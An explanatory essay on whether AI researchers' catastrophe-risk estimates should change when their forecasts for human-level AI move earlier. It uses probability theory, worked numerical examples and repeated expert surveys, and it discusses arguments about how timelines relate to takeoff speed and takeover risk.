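# Do expert beliefs about AI risk update coherently when capability forecasts change?

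## What does it mean for beliefs to update coherently?

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly surveyed AI specialists about when machines will match human abilities and what will happen to humanity if they do. An *upstream forecast* is a prediction of what AI will be able to do, and when. A *downstream judgment* is an estimate of what follows from those capabilities, such as the chance of a catastrophe. The downstream judgment ought to depend on the upstream forecast to some degree, since very capable AI must exist before it can cause a catastrophe. Probability theory determines how strong that dependence must be, and the requirement is weaker than one might expect.

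AI researchers' capability forecasts moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their risk estimates did not rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction, and the mean had dropped from 14% to 9%.

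Last year, a hypothetical expert expected human-level AI around 2060 and put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. This year, her *timeline* (her probability distribution over the date human-level AI arrives) has shifted a decade earlier, but she still puts the risk at 5%. Has she made a mistake?

### The arithmetic of one person's beliefs

A probability here is a degree of belief, so someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.05 is 5% confident that it is true. A person's beliefs are *coherent* if their probabilities follow the rules of probability, both at one time and across time. The rules for a single time are undemanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists three: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which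 it is true.

Let C be the proposition that human-level AI arrives by 2050, and R the proposition that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The *conditional probability* of R given C, written P(R|C), is the probability of R on the supposition that C is true. It equals the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of C. Since C either happens or fails to happen, the overall risk splits into two parts:

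P(R) = P(R|C)P(C) + P(R|not C)P(not C)

This is the *law of total probability*. Suppose the expert thinks C has a 50% chance of happening, and that the risk is 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Her estimate of the overall risk must then be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 5.5%. If she raises P(C) to 0.8 and keeps the two conditional probabilities the same, it becomes 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 8.2%.

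With the conditionals fixed, the change in risk is the change in P(C) multiplied by the gap between the two conditionals, here 0.3 × 0.09. Someone who thinks catastrophe is about equally likely with or without C can revise her timeline a lot while barely changing her risk estimate. Our expert's estimate can change more, but timeline changes alone can never raise it above 10%. Rounding can also hide small updates. If she had moved P(C) only from 0.5 to 0.6, her risk estimate would have gone from 5.5% to 6.4%, and if she rounds her survey answers to the nearest multiple of five, she would have reported 5% both times.

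The wording of the question also matters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the risk question from surveys in 2016 and 2019. Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", so their answers are already conditional probabilities, and becoming more confident that HLMI will arrive doesn't change them. An earlier expected date could still change an expert's answer if the expert thinks AI that arrives early is more dangerous than AI that arrives late, but the probability rules neither require nor forbid that belief.

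### Learning something, for certain or nearly

The law of total probability applies to beliefs held at the same time. Our expert satisfied it before her timeline changed, and she can satisfy it afterwards with many different risk estimates, provided her conditional probabilities change to match. The law therefore allows a new estimate of 8.2% but doesn't require it. Requiring it takes a further rule about how beliefs should change.

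For evidence that settles a question, the standard rule is *conditionalization*: after learning C, a person's new probability for any claim should equal their old probability for it given C. Suppose the expert's original view is represented by 1,000 equally likely futures. Human-level AI arrives by 2050 (C) in 500 of them, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. Of the other 500, five do. If she learns for certain that C is true, she rules out the 500 futures without it and treats the rest as still equally likely. Catastrophe occurs in 50 of the remaining 500, so her probability of catastrophe becomes 10%.

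News about AI rarely settles a question completely. A strong benchmark result might make human-level AI by 2050 seem more likely without making it certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a rule for such cases. In his example, a gambler sees dark clouds over a racecourse, becomes more confident that the track will be muddy, and so becomes more confident in a horse that runs well in mud. Under *Jeffrey's rule*, the expert increases the number of futures with C to 800 of the 1,000, reduces the others to 200, and keeps the proportions within each group the same. She now has 80 catastrophes in the first group and two in the second, which makes 82 in 1,000, the same 8.2% as before.

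Both rules assume what philosophers call *rigidity*, which means that the evidence changes the probability of C but not the probabilities given C or given not C. According to *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022), conditionalization is appropriate when experience makes some proposition certain and leaves a person's conditional beliefs unchanged. Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive rules of belief from the aim of being accurate, and they find that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with that aim unless rigidity holds. Jeffrey never treated rigidity as a strict requirement.

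People can have good reasons to depart from Jeffrey's rule. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg imagines someone who glimpses a jelly bean that looks red. Learning that the lighting was tricky would not have changed her beliefs about the bean's colour before the glimpse, but afterwards it should make her doubt that the bean is red. The glimpse has connected her beliefs about colour and lighting, and Jeffrey's rule cannot produce that connection when applied to colour alone. Benchmark scores are similar. A report that the test questions had leaked into the training data would not affect someone's confidence in C before the score came out, but it ought to lower that confidence once a high score has raised it.

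More importantly for AI risk, a single piece of news can affect both terms. Suppose a new model is far more capable than expected and far easier for humans to control. An expert might reasonably raise P(C) and lower P(R|C) in response.

So the expert who says 5.5% both times may still have updated coherently. With P(C) at 0.8 and the risk without C still at 1%, her total comes to 5.5% only if P(R|C) has fallen from 10% to about 6.6%, so she must now believe that human-level AI by 2050 is about a third less dangerous than she thought last year. If she can say what persuaded her of that, her beliefs are coherent. If the suggestion surprises her, she has probably updated her timeline and forgotten to update her overall risk. A survey that records only those two numbers cannot distinguish the two cases.

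### Why obey the rules?

The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose someone is 75% confident of a proposition and 30% confident of its negation. She would then consider it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $105 to collect $100, a loss she could have worked out in advance. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. Anyone whose probabilities violate the rules of probability is open to one, and obeying the rules prevents this, at least within a suitably restricted class of bets. Almost no one answering an AI survey is placing bets, but in more careful versions of the argument, the sure loss is a symptom of valuing the same thing in two ways at once.

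David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out his method, which applies to our expert. Suppose her P(C) is still 0.5 and she plans to keep saying 5.5% even if C comes true. We ignore the difficulty of collecting on a bet about catastrophe. A bookmaker who knows her plan proceeds as follows.

1. He sells her, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe follows C, with her money back if C never happens. The price matches her current P(R|C), so she thinks it fair.
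2. He also sells her, for $2.25, a ticket that pays $4.50 if C happens. That is fair at even odds.
3. If C fails, she gets her $10 back and is down $2.25.
4. If C happens, she collects $4.50 on the second ticket. But by her new estimate the first ticket is worth only $5.50, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price. She has taken in $10 and paid out $12.25, and is again down $2.25.

Bas van Fraassen objected that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone only if he knows at the start that she will depart from conditionalization, and in which direction. Otherwise he cannot tell which tickets to sell and which to buy. He has no sure profit if she has no such plan and finds, when the time comes, that her view of P(R|C) has changed. The argument therefore counts only against *planning* to violate the rule, not against every violation. Between two surveys, an expert may rethink how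 dangerous advanced AI would be, and no bookmaker could have exploited her for it.

There are also reasons to doubt the method itself. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that the same kind of reasoning supports the Reflection Principle, which requires a person to defer now to whatever she expects to believe later, and that this principle has compelling counterexamples. David Christensen imagines a man who has swallowed a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly, but who should not start believing it now. Gallow argues that the diachronic betting arguments for both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule are invalid. Some philosophers go further and reject rules for changing beliefs altogether, holding that a person's beliefs should depend only on her total evidence at the moment. Others, including Schwarz (2025) in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*,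 maintain that rationality does constrain how beliefs change over time.

We can still hold experts to a fairly modest standard. Their probabilities at any one time should obey the rules of probability, and if a conditional probability changes over time, something they have learned or thought through should explain the change.

### Coherent beliefs can be wrong

*Accuracy* is how well beliefs match the world, and coherence does not guarantee it. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether an AI system will pass a certain exam this year. The first gives 2% to a pass and 98% to a failure, which is coherent because the probabilities sum to 100%. The second gives 95% to a pass and, when asked separately, 10% to a failure, which is incoherent because the probabilities sum to 105%. The system passes. One common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the truth,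 counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the results, so a lower score is better. The incoherent forecaster scores 0.0125 and the coherent one 1.92.

Incoherence still reduces accuracy. If the second forecaster had lowered both probabilities by the same amount, to 92.5% and 7.5%, he would have scored slightly better whether the system passed or failed. A theorem shows that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. Many philosophers consider this a better reason to be coherent than the risk of losing money to a bookmaker. But his improvement would have been tiny compared with the gap between his score and his rival's, and the theorem doesn't show that her coherent probabilities were accurate.

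The difference between coherence and accuracy matters for AI risk because nobody can yet check the accuracy of an expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100, but we can already check whether the expert's beliefs are coherent. An expert who passes the coherence check could still be badly wrong about the danger, and might judge it less accurately than one who fails.

### Groups are not people

Most published figures describe groups, usually by their medians. A group's medians can violate the law of total probability even when each member's beliefs satisfy it. The three invented respondents below illustrate this, with C and R defined as before.

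| | Chance of C | Risk if C | Risk if not C | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 2% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Dora | 50% | 40% | 1% | 20.5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |

Each person's row is coherent, but applying the law to the medians gives an overall risk of 5.5%, about twice the median of the three reported risks. The figures differ because the medians come from different people. Dora has the middle timeline, while Ben has the middle estimate of the danger.

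The problem is worse when beliefs change over time. Suppose Dora alone reads some news and raises her chance of C from 50% to 80%, leaving her conditionals fixed as Jeffrey's rule requires. Her own risk rises to 32.2%. The median chance of C also rises from 50% to 80%, but the median risk stays at 2.8% because Ben's estimate is still the middle one and has not changed. Anyone reading only the medians would see a large change in the chance of C and no change in risk, and might conclude that these experts are incoherent, even though all three are fully coherent.

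Averages work better than medians, within limits. The mean of the overall risks in the table is 8.4%, and averaging the three people's probabilities for every combination of C and R gives a single coherent set of beliefs. A theorem in *Consensus in Motion* (2025) helps explain why medians fail here. Under certain conditions, a weighted average is the only way to combine probabilities one proposition at a time while respecting certainties that everyone shares.

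But averaging the members' beliefs before updating gives a different result from averaging them afterward. If all three learn that C is true and conditionalize, the mean of their new risk estimates is 17.3%. If their beliefs are averaged first and then conditionalized on C, the estimate is 14.9%. Combining probabilities by multiplying instead of adding removes this discrepancy, but the group's probabilities are then no longer additive. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can avoid both problems, along with the sensible reply that a pooled distribution doesn't represent any person's beliefs and so need not behave as if it did.

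Doing the arithmetic for each person before summarising the results avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimates AI's share of all catastrophic risk this way, computing each respondent's ratio before taking the median.

### The kinds of evidence

Four sorts of study bear on whether experts update coherently, and each leaves out something the others supply.

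The largest surveys, such as the one by Grace and colleagues, draw a fresh sample each time. They are good at detecting a shift in a profession's opinion, but they cannot show that anyone changed their mind because they do not follow individuals from one survey to the next. The 2023 survey also recruited from six publication venues, up from two in the previous survey, although the researchers found that this made little difference to the answers. Many questions went only to random subsets of respondents, so the beliefs one would want to compare often belong to different people.

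In a *panel*, the same people answer the same question more than once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 people rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, about nine months apart. Some were AI experts and the rest were *superforecasters*, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts' mean rose by only 0.20 of a level. Although the average changes were small, 15% of participants went up by more than a full level and 11% went down by more than one. Surveying a different sample each time could not have shown these individual changes. But estimates alone don't show whether the changes were warranted. Judging that would also require people's conditional probabilities, or at least their reasons.

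Forecasting tournaments add incentives and argument. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in a four-stage process that rewarded accurate predictions and persuasive explanations. A tournament can show whether people change their forecasts after hearing the other side's best arguments, and it can score them on questions that resolve soon, but not on extinction. A failure to converge doesn't show that anyone is incoherent, because two coherent people who start with very different beliefs can still disagree widely after hearing the same arguments.

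Conditional elicitation, which means asking people for their probabilities under stated conditions, comes closest to the equation because it provides the terms directly. In the mid-2026 wave of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures can't be put directly into the two-term law above because the panel also considered a moderate scenario, so "slow" is not the same as "not rapid". But they show that these experts think the risk is substantially higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, so a large shift in their expectations about progress should also shift their risk estimates, unless something else has changed.

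When a person says what she would believe if C happened, she is only predicting how she would update. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group of superforecasters how much various events would change their estimates of AI extinction risk, which measured the updates they expected to make. Many of the events had deadlines in 2030 or later, and the institute left it to future work to check whether the forecasters would update as they had said.

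## How far should a risk estimate move when powerful AI is expected sooner?

So far, the calculation has applied the law of total probability to only two cases, one where human-level AI arrives by 2050 and one where it doesn't. A timeline can cover many periods, and someone who brings hers forward moves probability from later periods to earlier ones. How much her risk estimate should change depends on how dangerous she thinks AI would be if it arrived in each period.

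### Adding up over arrival dates

Cut the future into periods that don't overlap and that leave nothing out, including the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. Then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = Σ P(arrival in period) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | arrival in period)

where Σ means adding up the products for all the periods. The expert below uses three periods, and her timeline has just shortened a lot.

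| | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2100 | After 2100 or never | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if AI arrives then | 10% | 5% | 0% | |
| Chance of arrival, last year | 30% | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of arrival, this year | 60% | 30% | 10% | 7.5% |

The zero is there because AI that arrives after 2100 can't cause a catastrophe before then. This assumes, as a simplification, that nothing weaker than human-level AI could cause one. Last year's total was 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 5%, and this year's is 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 7.5%. If only her timeline has changed, her estimate must rise by half.

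One point of that 2.5-point rise comes from the 2100 deadline alone. Her chance of AI arriving by then went from 70% to 90%, so her total would have risen from 3.5% to 4.5% even if she thought AI carried the same 5% risk whenever it arrived this century. The other 1.5 points come from her view that early AI is twice as dangerous. For an expert who was already 99% sure of arrival by 2100, the deadline would add almost nothing, and her estimate should move only if she thinks the arrival date affects the danger.

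Suppose the same news also reassured her, and she cuts the risk from early arrival to 5%, the same as for later arrival. Her total is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 5%, or 4.5%. Her beliefs are coherent even though she expects AI much sooner and her risk estimate has fallen slightly. The shorter timeline added 2.5 percentage points, and the lower risk from early arrival subtracted 3. To report exactly 5% in both years, she would have to cut the risk from early arrival to about 5.8%.

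The conditional risks also depend on an assumption about how soon after arrival a catastrophe would come. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *step risks*, which spike around a single event, and *state risks*, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The paper treats superintelligent AI as a step risk because either the catastrophe follows soon after arrival or the AI is capable enough to prevent later ones. On that view, arrival in either 2040 or 2080 leaves plenty of time for the catastrophe to happen by 2100. If advanced AI instead carried a steady risk of 0.2% a year, the risk by 2100 would be about 11% for arrival in 2040 (60 years of exposure) and about 4% for arrival in 2080 (20 years). An expert who thinks the risk is steady must therefore raise her estimate when her timeline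 shortens, even if she thinks the AI is equally dangerous in every decade.

### Three questions about risk

Researchers can ask about "the risk from AI" in at least three ways, and a change in timeline affects the answers differently.

The table gives *risk by a date*. This estimate includes the chance that powerful AI doesn't arrive by that date, so it must change when the probability of arrival moves between periods that carry different risks.

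*Risk given that the capability ever arrives* leaves out both the deadline and the chance of no arrival, as in the HLMI survey question, so the answer moves only if the danger depends on the date. If our expert puts the eventual risk at 10% for arrival before 2040 and 5% for any later arrival, including after 2100, her answer goes from 6.5% to 8%. (This treats the last column of the table as late arrivals, not as a chance of never.)

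Under the rigidity assumption, an expert's estimate of *risk given arrival at a stated date* should not change when only her timeline changes. If it does change, she has also changed her mind about the danger.

| Question | Last year | This year, if only the timeline moved |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Risk if AI ever arrives | 6.5% | 8% |
| Risk if AI arrives before 2040 | 10% | 10% |

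The last row needs a caveat, because a period as wide as "before 2040" can make a change in timeline alone look like a change of view about danger. Suppose her 10% averages a 15% risk if powerful AI arrives before 2032 and a 5% risk if it arrives between then and 2040, and she once thought the two equally likely. If she now thinks the earlier arrival is three times as likely as the later one, the average becomes 12.5%, although her risk estimate for each period has not changed.

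Readers can easily compare risk estimates without noticing that they answer different questions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists a survey average of 18% for the chance that HLMI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) beside Toby Ord's 10% for unaligned AI in the twenty-first century. The survey's figure assumes that HLMI arrives, whereas Ord's allows for the possibility that such AI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who gave arrival this century a 55% chance could accept both numbers, since 0.55 × 18% is 9.9%.

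### Why earlier AI might be more dangerous

The most direct argument for raising the estimate is that earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, arrival ten years sooner would raise the risk by about ten points. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also assumes that the risk at launch falls as safety work advances, but by a proportion of the remaining risk rather than a fixed number of points.

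The two shapes imply different updates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its remaining value each year, it is about 30% after ten years, 18% after twenty and 11% after thirty. Bringing arrival forward from thirty years away to twenty adds about 7 points, while bringing it forward from ten years away to now adds 20. So two experts who agree that more time reduces risk, and who shorten their timelines equally, can have reason to change their risk estimates by very different amounts. Nobody has measured either curve. The 2022 paper describes its figures as very uncertain, and Bostrom tries a wide range of values.

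Institutions need time as well. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI is doing all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It puts the risk of an AI takeover lower in the later worlds. Governments and philanthropists would have had longer to notice the problem and spend money on it, and the world would have another eight to eighteen years of science to draw on.

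Forethought also expects later AI to come with a slower *takeoff*, the transition from AI that matches people to AI that far surpasses them. One reason is that if every improvement in AI is hard to make, the first human-level system arrives late and progress after it is slow too. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, agrees that slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines. Takeoff speed matters because the most workable safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these safeguards work less well if each model is far more capable than the last.

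The simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) show the same pattern. The feedback loop of AI improving AI is at least as strong as in the team's earlier AI 2027 forecast in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs where AI reaches superhuman coding ability in 2027. This is weaker support than it looks, because the developers built in a correlation between how fast coding skill improves and how fast research judgment does. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, isn't sure the result is right and suspects that a later takeoff could be extremely fast, because far more computing power will have accumulated by then.

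### Why earlier AI might be safer

Kokotajlo's doubt is close to the main argument on the other side. A *hardware overhang*, or compute overhang, is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly turn over to AI. The bigger the stock when someone finds the right method, the bigger the jump. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", because an early start would leave less of an overhang and make coordination easier. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost everything people can.)

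*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops this more fully, although its two authors don't entirely believe it. They concede that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes early. They also value a month during takeoff more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and regulators can respond to something they can see. They add that early AI would come from a few Western companies, most of which at least acknowledged the danger, and that coordination gets harder as the number of competitors grows. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly argues that cheap hardware would let small teams with no safety staff build dangerous systems.

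The sooner powerful AI arrives, the likelier it is also to be a descendant of today's language models, which learn first from human writing and pick up a good deal about what people value. Forethought contrasts these models with a system that learned from scratch to win at StarCraft, which would be much harder to teach human goals. Forethought finds this the most convincing argument against its own view, but still thinks the overall risk is probably lower on longer timelines.

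The overhang argument has drawn sharper criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, reply in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that using up the spare hardware doesn't guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might soon find better algorithms and chip designs, after which thousands of faster successors could run on the same machines. They also point out that Altman made the overhang argument and then went on to build far more computing hardware. This inconsistency, which Lovely also criticizes in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, counts against Altman's sincerity more than against the argument itself.

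Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay raised a more useful objection, that if AGI came very soon, the overhang would already be large because developers would not yet have spent all they could on computing power. Altman's claim makes more sense if research stops for ten years while chips keep improving, and then finishes almost at once, than if research takes ten years of steady work. AGI arrives in ten years in both cases, so an expert's risk estimate for that timeline depends on why she thinks it would take that long.

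On balance, the case that earlier AI is more dangerous seems stronger, mainly because it rests on several independent mechanisms, whereas the overhang argument depends on a particular story about the delay. But an expert could coherently reach the opposite judgment, and a shorter timeline could then justify lowering her estimate of how dangerous AI would be if it arrived.

The answer also depends on which catastrophe the question is about. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, meaning fewer than twenty people controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming AI doesn't take over. For powerful AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045, one gave 76%, 80% and 75%, and the other about 80%, 87% and 80%, so both thought concentration of power was least likely with the middle date. Both estimated that the risk of other disasters, such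 as war and engineered pandemics, rises with later dates, from 3% to 5% in one set of estimates and from 1.5% to 4.5% in the other. They called some of these numbers "illegible guesses". Still, an expert who shared them would have to update in different directions depending on whether a survey asked about takeover, dictatorship or disaster from any cause.

### A poll on risk by arrival date

Few people have put numbers on how risk varies with arrival date. The forecaster Eli Lifland, writing as elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, knew of no earlier survey on the question. In a poll posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where AI risk is often discussed, Lifland asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in a given period, with a separate question for each of five periods. About forty people answered each question. The forecasting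 platform Metaculus (2022) opened its own version the following month, and its figures are in the last column.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of arrival | Lifland's risk | Poll median, roughly | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 87% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 8% | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 55% | 65% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 25% | 50% | 46% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 34% | 15% |

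Both groups give much lower risk estimates for later arrival dates. The last Metaculus period ends in 2099. But the groups disagree so much about the level of risk that the poll can't be used to measure how dangerous AI is. Its respondents were volunteers from forums that attract people already worried about AI, and at least one of them accidentally voted twice. A reader also pointed out that the post didn't define AGI. Metaculus forecasters are a different group but are also self-selected, and their question isn't due to resolve until 2125.

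Lifland gave a chance of arrival for each period and checked the sum, which the poll did not ask anyone else to do. Weighting the risk for each period by its chance of arrival gives a total of 50.45%, close to the overall estimate of about 50% Lifland had made beforehand. A change of timeline can have little effect on this total, and could never push it outside the 45% to 65% range of Lifland's conditional risks. Moving the 38% chance of arrival after 2060 into the 2030s would add 3.8 percentage points. For another respondent, who put the risk at 75% for the 2030s and 50% for after 2060, the same move would add 9.5 points.

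Two respondents went against the trend and gave a higher risk for arrival after 2060 than for arrival before 2025. One of them gave 63% for the late date and 28% for the early one, so a shift from very late to very early arrival would lower that person's risk estimate. Another respondent was surprised by how high their own estimates for late arrival were and explained them in the comments. AGI might arrive in 2042 because the problem was hard, but it might also arrive then because an accident led to a fifteen-year ban, which ended when North Korea built AGI despite it. The conditional probability covers all the ways AGI could arrive late, and some of them are worse than slow progress alone.

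### What a researcher must measure

A researcher can't call a flat risk estimate incoherent without knowing the person's overall estimate, their probability of arrival in each period, including after the deadline, and their estimate of the risk given arrival in each. The capability, the catastrophe and the deadline must also stay the same from one survey to the next. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind. An expert whose idea of AGI has become more modest since the last survey can consistently report an earlier date and the same risk.

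The first check is whether an expert's answers within a single survey agree. Suppose our expert now gives arrival chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, conditional risks of 10%, 5% and zero, and an overall risk of 5%. Her arrival chances and conditional risks imply an overall risk of 7.5%, so her answers are incoherent, whatever she learned during the year. If she instead gives a conditional risk of 5.8% for early arrival, her answers agree, and the researcher should ask why she now thinks early AI is safer.

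The researcher should also work out how large a change to expect before looking for one. With Lifland's conditional risks, moving ten percentage points of probability from after 2060 into the 2030s should raise a 50% estimate to 51%, a change that rounding would hide.

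## What have repeated surveys of AI researchers found?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The first three rounds are a main reason for suspecting that experts' timelines and their risk estimates have not changed together.

### From thousands of answers to one date

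In 2016 and 2022 the team recruited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 they invited a random half of the people who had published at either conference the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published at any of six venues. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 (15%) responded. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that this raised the response rate substantially.

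Each person who got the HLMI timing question gave three estimates. Half of them named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three estimates, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. In the 2023 survey, they counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

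The resulting year is often called the median forecast, but it is the year when the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 80%, 50% and 5%. The middle researcher's 50% date is 2045, but the average probability is only 45%, so the combined date is later. In December 2024, AI Impacts (2024) published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski that examined how best to analyse such forecasts. AI Impacts also released new charts and open-source code, which lets outsiders rerun the analysis with other choices.

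The direction of the 2023 change doesn't seem to depend on these choices. Because of the question wording, people who gave years produced much earlier dates than people who gave probabilities. But even the later of those two forecasts was 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Before fitting any curves, the researchers discarded some contradictory answers. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone became less likely as the deadline moved later, such as 30% within 20 years and 20% within 50. These answers are incoherent because whatever happens within 20 years also happens within 50. The discarded sets made up about 3% of the total, compared with just under 2% in 2022. Many of these people had probably misread the question. Some also gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing the chance among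 separate periods. The published forecasts therefore exclude the most obvious contradictions.

### What moved and what didn't

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Extremely bad outcome, median | Extremely bad outcome, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 9% |

Grace and colleagues compare the means only for 2022 and 2023. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds almost the same as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap of about seventy years between the two forecast dates is at least partly another wording effect.

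Timelines in the table shortened mainly between 2022 and 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely moved, and the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The shift between 2022 and 2023 was uneven. The middle of the HLMI curve moved much earlier, but the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, and the 32 tasks in both surveys moved an average of one year earlier.

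Opinions about outcomes and forecasts of the HLMI date changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely changed, but the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 68%. The HLMI date then shifted by 13 years, while neither of those figures changed much.

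The 5% figure is also less stable than it appears in the table. In 2019 a different team re-interviewed some of the 2016 respondents and also put the outcome question to authors from the same two conferences. Their median answer for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues.

### Did the risk estimates have to change?

The outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, so a respondent who now expects it sooner has to change her answer only if she thinks the danger depends on when it arrives.

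How much a researcher should raise her risk estimate when her timeline shortens depends on how much she thinks preparation time reduces the risk. Suppose her estimate is 5% and her whole timeline moves 13 years earlier. If she believes each extra year of preparation removes 5% of the remaining risk, her estimate should rise to 9.7%. If she believes each year removes only 1%, it should rise to 5.7%, and she would probably still write 5%.

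In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one, and the rest the current speed. This comes close to asking how danger varies with arrival date, which the surveys didn't cover, but it is an imperfect guide because optimism depends on benefits as well as dangers. Still, if researchers disagree about whether speed is good or bad, some should lower their risk estimates when timelines shorten while others raise theirs, and the median estimate may not move at all.

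Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk much higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which suggests a stronger link between the pace of progress and risk. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If the 2023 survey respondents thought the same way, some offsetting good news would be needed to explain why their median did not change. But the panel compared two very different paths to 2030, a far sharper contrast than a change of date.

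Some other answers suggest that researchers' expectations about what follows HLMI stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then. If researchers had come to expect faster change after HLMI as well as an earlier arrival, these numbers should have gone up.

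The surveys also included questions specifically about extinction. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues report the following answers.

| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
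| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
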